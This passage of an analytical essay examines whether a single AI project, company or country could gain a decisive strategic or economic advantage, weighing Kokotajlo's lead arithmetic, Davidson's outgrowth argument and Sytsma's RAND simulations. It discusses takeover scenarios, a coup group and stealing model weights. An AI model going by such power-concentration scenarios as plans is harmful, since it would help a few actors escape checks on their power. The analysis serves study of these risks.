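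A gradual takeoff can still be quick. Astral Codex Ten describes a model that Davidson published in 2023, in which AI goes from being able to do a fifth of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and far exceeds human ability within another year. The model has 16 main inputs, many of them guesses, and the sharp acceleration disappears if AI researchers can't usefully work in parallel or have to wait for slower humans and machines.

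Progress so far has fit Christiano's view better. AI became a large industry well before anyone had a superintelligent system, and several companies sell models of similar ability. AI systems can still gain individual skills suddenly, as they did with ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games in 2026. Yudkowsky's argument is about a discovery that nobody has made yet, so smooth progress up to now is only weak evidence against it.

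### How long a lead would be enough

Even a gradual takeoff might leave one project far ahead. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, put the chance that a single project or AI could gain such an advantage at 30% or more, taking for granted Christiano's forecast of something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. His argument has four steps:

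1. In the industrial era, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could probably have taken over the world.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years is worth as much as 30 years was then.
3. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, and a well-funded project could keep or extend one for a few years.
4. So there is a reasonable chance that one project will be able to take over the world.

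To support the first step, Kokotajlo notes that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. He also uses the Elo scale from chess to guess that Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910, which means a 90% chance of winning. One reader objected that the German tanks would have run out of fuel because the industry of 1910 could not have supplied it. The same reader pointed to Afghanistan, where American forces had an enormous technological lead after 2001 but still failed politically, which suggests that a 30-year lead may be enough to defeat an army but not to rule a country.

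A later passage in the essay seems to contain a slip. Kokotajlo imagines the leader's advantage narrowing to six months and equates that with 15 to 150 years of industrial progress. At 10 to 100 times the industrial pace, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years.

### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

Kokotajlo himself found a bigger mistake in the third step, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused two measures of a lead. One is the number of ideas that the leader has and its rival lacks. The other is the clock time the rival needs to reach the leader's current position.

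He compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This represents projects that keep all their ideas secret and make progress in proportion to what they know. Ideas that everyone can use are like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If the wind provides 90% of the leading car's acceleration, the distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks a great deal.

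Suppose a leader has 60 secret ideas and its rival gains 20 ideas a year, all of them public. The leader is then three years ahead. Now suppose progress becomes ten times faster, so that each year the leader gains 180 ideas from public research and 20 from its own secret work, while the rival gains only the public ones. After a year the leader is 80 ideas ahead, but the rival can gain that many in about five months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 540 secret ideas.

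A shorter lead in time would not matter if the remaining ideas were enough for a takeover. In this example, 30 years of progress at the old pace amounts to 600 ideas. The table shows how long the leader would take to build up 600 secret ideas, starting from 60, if nothing leaked:

| Pace of progress | 10% of the leader's new ideas are its own secrets | 30% are its own secrets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 27 years | 9 years |
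| 100 times faster | 2.7 years | 11 months |

Kokotajlo still thinks that a company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. On these invented numbers, he would be right only if the speedup in progress were much closer to 100-fold than to tenfold. But the example treats all ideas as equally valuable, and a single secret about how to disable submarines could matter more than hundreds of other ideas.

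### Keeping secrets and paying for them

The leader also has to keep its ideas from leaking. Britain failed to stop its early industrial technology from going abroad. Kokotajlo thinks an AI project would do better, because spies would need about as long as ever to get hired and win people's trust, while the project would produce secrets 10 or 100 times faster. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still tested its first bomb four years after the Americans. Kokotajlo concluded in his review that a decisive advantage is probably more likely in an AI takeoff than in the past, but he was unsure whether slow spying would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads.

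Theft threatens a lead in AI more directly than it threatened the American lead in atomic bombs. Soviet scientists had to build reactors and factories before they could use what the spies told them, but a trained AI model is a set of files. A thief with enough chips could run a stolen model almost at once, without understanding how its developers made it. The thief might have more trouble improving the model, especially if the leader's staff had months of experience with methods that nobody else had seen.

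Secrecy can also be expensive. Christiano objected that a company that sells its technology can spend the income on more research, so one that hoards it should fall behind. Kokotajlo answered that AI projects can live for years on investors' money, as DeepMind had done. That was plausible in 2019, but relying on investors gets harder as research costs rise, and in a booming economy investors who refused to sell anything would soon be poor compared with those who sold. A company can avoid much of this loss by selling access to a model while keeping its methods secret, and by saving its best model for its own researchers.

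A state can pay for a secret project more easily than a company can, because it can tax a whole AI industry to fund it. This fits Christiano's concession that he expected major powers to need less and less time to pull ahead as progress sped up. His objection is therefore much stronger against a company acting alone than against the United States or China.

### Leads in 2026

No company has recently stayed ahead on every measure. OpenAI had the best score on Humanity's Last Exam when the test came out in early 2025, and Anthropic had it by August 2026. Anthropic led on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, but OpenAI took first place in September. Anthropic then took first place on a widely cited general index in November. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models by about three months on average, though that gap may have changed since.

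At ten times the industrial pace, a three-month lead would equal only two and a half years of industrial progress. At 100 times, it would equal 25 years, close to the 30 that Kokotajlo thought sufficient. But the leader couldn't count on still being three months ahead by then, because the same acceleration would help rivals catch up.

These comparisons cover only models that companies have released or let others test, so outsiders can't tell how one company's unreleased models compare with another's. Test scores also don't measure how many chips each project has, and a project with more chips could run more copies of an equally good model.

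Leads can shrink for safety reasons too. Some leading developers paused parts of their training in 2026. A company that stops for a month while its rivals continue loses a month of its lead, so a developer three months ahead could use up its whole lead fixing one serious fault. It would have to choose between falling behind, continuing with a system it doesn't trust, and persuading its rivals to stop as well.

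## Whether one economy could outgrow the rest

A lead of a few months might matter much more if it made the leader's whole economy grow faster than everyone else's. The leader could then eventually produce nearly all of the world's output without outwitting other traders or attacking anyone. Tom Davidson explores this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He calls his conclusions tentative and deliberately doesn't consider whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

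### Growth that speeds up

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. When countries grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes stay fixed. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one, and if both grow by 2% a year, it will still be eight times as large in a century.

Davidson expects growth to speed up once AI and robots can do nearly all work. A country that earns more today can build more factories, but it can't quickly raise more adults to work in them. If machines do the work, the country can spend its extra output on more workers, who produce more output, which pays for still more workers. Larger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

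*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is an economy's starting size, *t* is the time in years and *k* sets the pace. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times the economy's current size. With *k* = 0.05, two economies that start at 1 and 0.8 develop as follows:

| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 0.8 | 4% | 1.25 |
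| 10 | 2 | 10% | 1.33 | 6.7% | 1.5 |
| 18 | 10 | 50% | 2.86 | 14% | 3.5 |
| 19 | 20 | 100% | 3.33 | 17% | 6 |

The equation makes the larger economy infinite in year 20, which can't happen, but one economy could far outgrow another without infinite output. Suppose one country's output is 50% larger than another's. At 3% growth, the smaller country is about 14 years behind. If both follow the same path and the leader is still 14 years ahead when output doubles every two years, the leader will be seven doublings ahead, with 128 times the other's output. It will then produce more than 99% of their combined output.

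### Trade, supplies and copying

The table treats each economy as closed, but countries trade, and Davidson accepts that a group of countries trading freely would grow like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

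Davidson thinks the United States could come to produce more than half of world output through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would go from a quarter to about 73%. But Britain's share only rose from about 1% to 8%, which is weak evidence that any country could pass half. A bloc could pass half more easily, because on Davidson's figures the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce just over half, although they would have to act as one.

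No country makes everything it needs, either. The most advanced computer chips depend on machines from ASML, a Dutch company, and a country that stopped trading would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson replies that a leader might accept a temporary loss. If ending trade cut everyone's output to a third, a country with 60% of the total would still have 60%, and with output doubling every year it would recover in about 19 months. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms. But the leader keeps its share only if everyone's output falls by the same proportion. If the leader's output fell to a third and the others' only to a half, a lead of 60 to 40 would become a tie at 20 each.

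Davidson finds one objection most convincing, which is that followers can copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades because they could adopt technology others had already invented. AI may spread at least as easily. When OpenAI announced o1, an early reasoning model, it published a graph showing how performance improved with more computing, and Davidson thinks this alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also train on the output of a model they rent, or take apart a robot they have bought.

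The leading country's own companies would help other countries keep up. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so many of the best customers for American AI would be abroad. German workers might use it to build better robots with German machines, and those robots would then build the next generation in Germany. The American government could forbid such sales, but American companies would lose a lot of revenue and might lose their customers to Chinese competitors. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also predicts that commercial incentives will strongly influence how AI spreads.

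Governments may deliberately copy a leader's technology. In August, CNAS (2026) advised the United States to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China builds artificial general intelligence first. The term usually means AI that can do nearly everything people can. Kokotajlo's point that spies work at human speed is less reassuring for a leader whose rivals are only a few months behind, because the rivals' own AI could do much of the copying.

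The last objection is that a bloc that outgrew the rest could itself split in the same way. Imagine 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country faces less risk because its government can stop part of it from breaking away.

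Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only if it made a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is that the United States and its allies extend their existing chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also try. Although Davidson presents growth as needing no aggression, a country that saw itself being shut out for good would probably regard the embargo as a hostile act. It would have the same reasons for sabotage as a state that feared losing its nuclear deterrent.

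A lead in output could also be temporary, since followers would catch up once the leader ran out of things to invent. Davidson suggests that the leader could make the lead permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. The largest is sunlight in space, because only about a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. But a country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of this energy, unless the first country to arrive could take nearly all of it.

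### A single company

Davidson thinks it is unlikely but surprisingly plausible that one company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which would give it nearly all the world's mental labour. Then it would have to acquire more factories, machines and other physical capital than everyone else combined before a rival caught up.

The world has roughly $400 trillion of such capital, far too much to buy. A company that starts with $1 trillion would have $512 trillion after nine months if its machines could build copies of themselves fast enough to double every month. Davidson originally expected the first doubling to take about a year. At that rate, the company would need almost nine years to reach $400 trillion. He later became more optimistic about the company's chances, because AI might improve a great deal before the nine months began.

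A company would be better than a country at refusing deals that helped its rivals. But its factories would be on some country's territory, and Davidson expects that country's government to have strong security reasons to intervene. The company would have to hold the government off with lobbying and lawsuits while becoming an obvious threat.

### RAND's model of a self-reinforcing lead

Davidson's argument depends on whether a lead grows faster than others can copy it. Sytsma (2026) mathematically models this contest between a leader and a follower in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND. He calls a lead that keeps widening by itself a decisive economic advantage.

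The model tracks the gaps between the two sides in AI quality, in how widely their economies use AI, and in computing hardware. Some runs also track a gap in other capital. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means equality and 4.6 means a hundredfold lead. Better AI encourages wider use, and wider use provides experience that improves the AI. Both raise income, which pays for more hardware and so allows still wider use. Meanwhile, copying and catch-up investment shrink the gaps.

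In the simplest case, when hardware is plentiful and any initial head start has ended, two equations describe the technology gap *x* and the deployment gap *z*:

yearly change in *x* = −*ax* + *bz*

yearly change in *z* = *cx* − *dz*

Here *a* and *d* are how fast the two gaps close by themselves, *b* is how strongly wider use improves the technology, and *c* is how strongly better technology widens its use. Suppose *a* and *d* are both 0.2 and both gaps are 1. If *b* and *c* are 0.1, each gap shrinks at a rate of 0.2 but regains only 0.1, so the lead fades. If *b* and *c* are 0.3, each gap regains more than it loses, so the lead grows. In general, the gaps widen when *b* × *c* is greater than *a* × *d*.

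Two ordinary feedbacks can reinforce each other enough to produce a lasting lead in this model, so an intelligence explosion is not necessary. An explosion would be sufficient, however. Sytsma represents one by making *a* negative, so that the technology gap widens by itself. Nothing else in the model can then close the gap, because wider use only adds to it.

A hardware shortage can also help the leader. At first it prevents the leader from using its better AI everywhere. But if the leader earns more than the follower, it can buy more hardware, and the shortage then holds back the follower more.

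### Four thousand runs

Nobody knows the right values for these equations, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen inputs, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. Each run covered 20 simulated years. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly to differences in productivity. For most other inputs, every value within a range was equally likely.

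Some of the ranges are based on data. For example, the range for how fast followers catch up in using AI comes partly from how quickly smartphones spread. Other ranges are close to guesses. Sytsma assumes an AI worker is between 1 and 16 times as productive as a person, because it can work about four times as many hours and might be up to four times as efficient. He lets the strength of learning from wider use vary from 0 to 1, because there is no evidence to narrow it down.

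In 51% of the runs, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's by year 20, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for two decades. The share was 39% with the shortest head start and slow investment, and 62% with the longest head start and fast investment. In another 28% of all runs, the leader was on a diverging path but had not reached a hundredfold gap by year 20, and its income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's. In the remaining 21%, the two sides tended to converge.

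Of the 2,024 runs with a hundredfold gap, 1,942 involved technology that improved itself. Reinvestment in hardware caused the gap in 80 runs, and the loop between use and improvement caused it in two. The median time to reach the gap was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one, according to Sytsma's own summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*.

These shares depend on the range Sytsma chose for technology feedback, so the 51% should not be read as the chance that one side will dominate. Sytsma drew the feedback evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so in about five runs in eight it was positive, which means the technology gap tended to widen by itself. Roughly 78% of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5.5% of the rest. Someone who gave positive feedback a one-in-ten chance and accepted the rest of the model would get 13% instead of 51%.

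The label "intelligence explosion" is also broad, since it covers any value above zero. At 0.01, the technology gap would take about 70 years to double by itself. The upper limit of 0.5 assumes that half of all software progress matters to the wider economy and that the leader keeps a quarter of the extra speed. Halving either fraction would roughly halve the limit.

### Whether the follower can recover

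Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. With "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains, which slows both its research and its use of AI. With "ecosystem containment", the follower tries to keep other countries from adopting the leader's AI. The table gives the share of runs in which each policy prevented a hundredfold gap:

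| Policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 10% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19% |

Denial fails against an explosion partly because Sytsma's model assumes that even strong denial lowers the technology feedback by only 0.06, while the feedback can be as high as 0.5. The figures for cases without an explosion come from only about 80 runs.

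Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This conclusion fits the runs with an explosion fairly well, since strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps when it began early enough. In the runs without an explosion, force mattered a great deal, and starting strong denial somewhat later made little difference. A real follower would have trouble knowing which situation it was in. The leader in the model also never retaliates, although a country cut off from chips surely would.

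### The tasks AI can't do

The model has two sides, with no allies or third countries, and assumes that AI works reliably and stays under its operators' control. It also keeps the strength of each feedback the same however large the gap becomes. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster when they had more to copy, fewer leads would grow, and those that did would eventually level off, though possibly only after becoming very large.

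His most important assumption is that AI can replace human labour completely. Many economists doubt that this will happen soon, because production usually has weak links, tasks that hold up everything else. A factory with unlimited software still needs parts to arrive on time. Suppose a share *s* of the work becomes instant and free, while the rest takes as long as before and nothing can substitute for it. Total output then rises by a factor of

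1 / (1 − *s*)

Making half the work instant doubles output. Making 95% of it instant raises output 20-fold, and making 99% instant raises it 100-fold. This is why Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will not speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. He adds that weak links may bring the dangers sooner even as they delay the benefits, because an attacker who breaks one link can stop the whole chain.

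Sytsma considers a version in which AI replaces labour imperfectly, and finds that a decisive advantage can still arise. But in that version's formulas, enough AI can make up for any shortage of people. That isn't possible with true weak links, so his result doesn't answer the economists' objection.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use American data to estimate how much past growth came from automation. They attribute about half to it, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their talk at Princeton. Their forecasts vary widely with the assumptions. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites the paper's forecast that output will be 4% higher by 2040, which is less than a third of a percentage point of extra growth a year. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according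 to the blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Its author expects at least 30% because he thinks automation will come sooner.

Davidson's argument depends on output doubling every couple of years. At 13% annual growth, output doubles in just under six years, which is very fast by historical standards but well short of that pace. At 30%, a common threshold for "explosive" growth, it doubles in a little over two and a half years, which is nearly fast enough.

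### Slow adoption

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives another reason for doubt. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products with them, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The last step usually takes decades. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, when owners had redesigned whole factories around the motors and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar path, especially in areas such as medicine where mistakes are dangerous and regulators are cautious.

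They also warn against measuring adoption by counting users. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Both the models and how much people use them have changed considerably since then. Still, a country can have the best AI in the world for years before most of its economy depends on it.

Slow adoption would give followers time to copy the leader, provided it was slow everywhere. A government that could force its companies to reorganise might gain a large lead over one that had to persuade them, even if the first government's AI was slightly worse. Robots that build more robots in new factories would also avoid some of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, because there would be no existing staff to retrain. The factories would still need land, electricity, raw materials and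 permits.

Even a country that outgrew everyone else would still face its rivals' nuclear weapons. Sytsma explicitly leaves open whether economic dominance would lead to military or political power.
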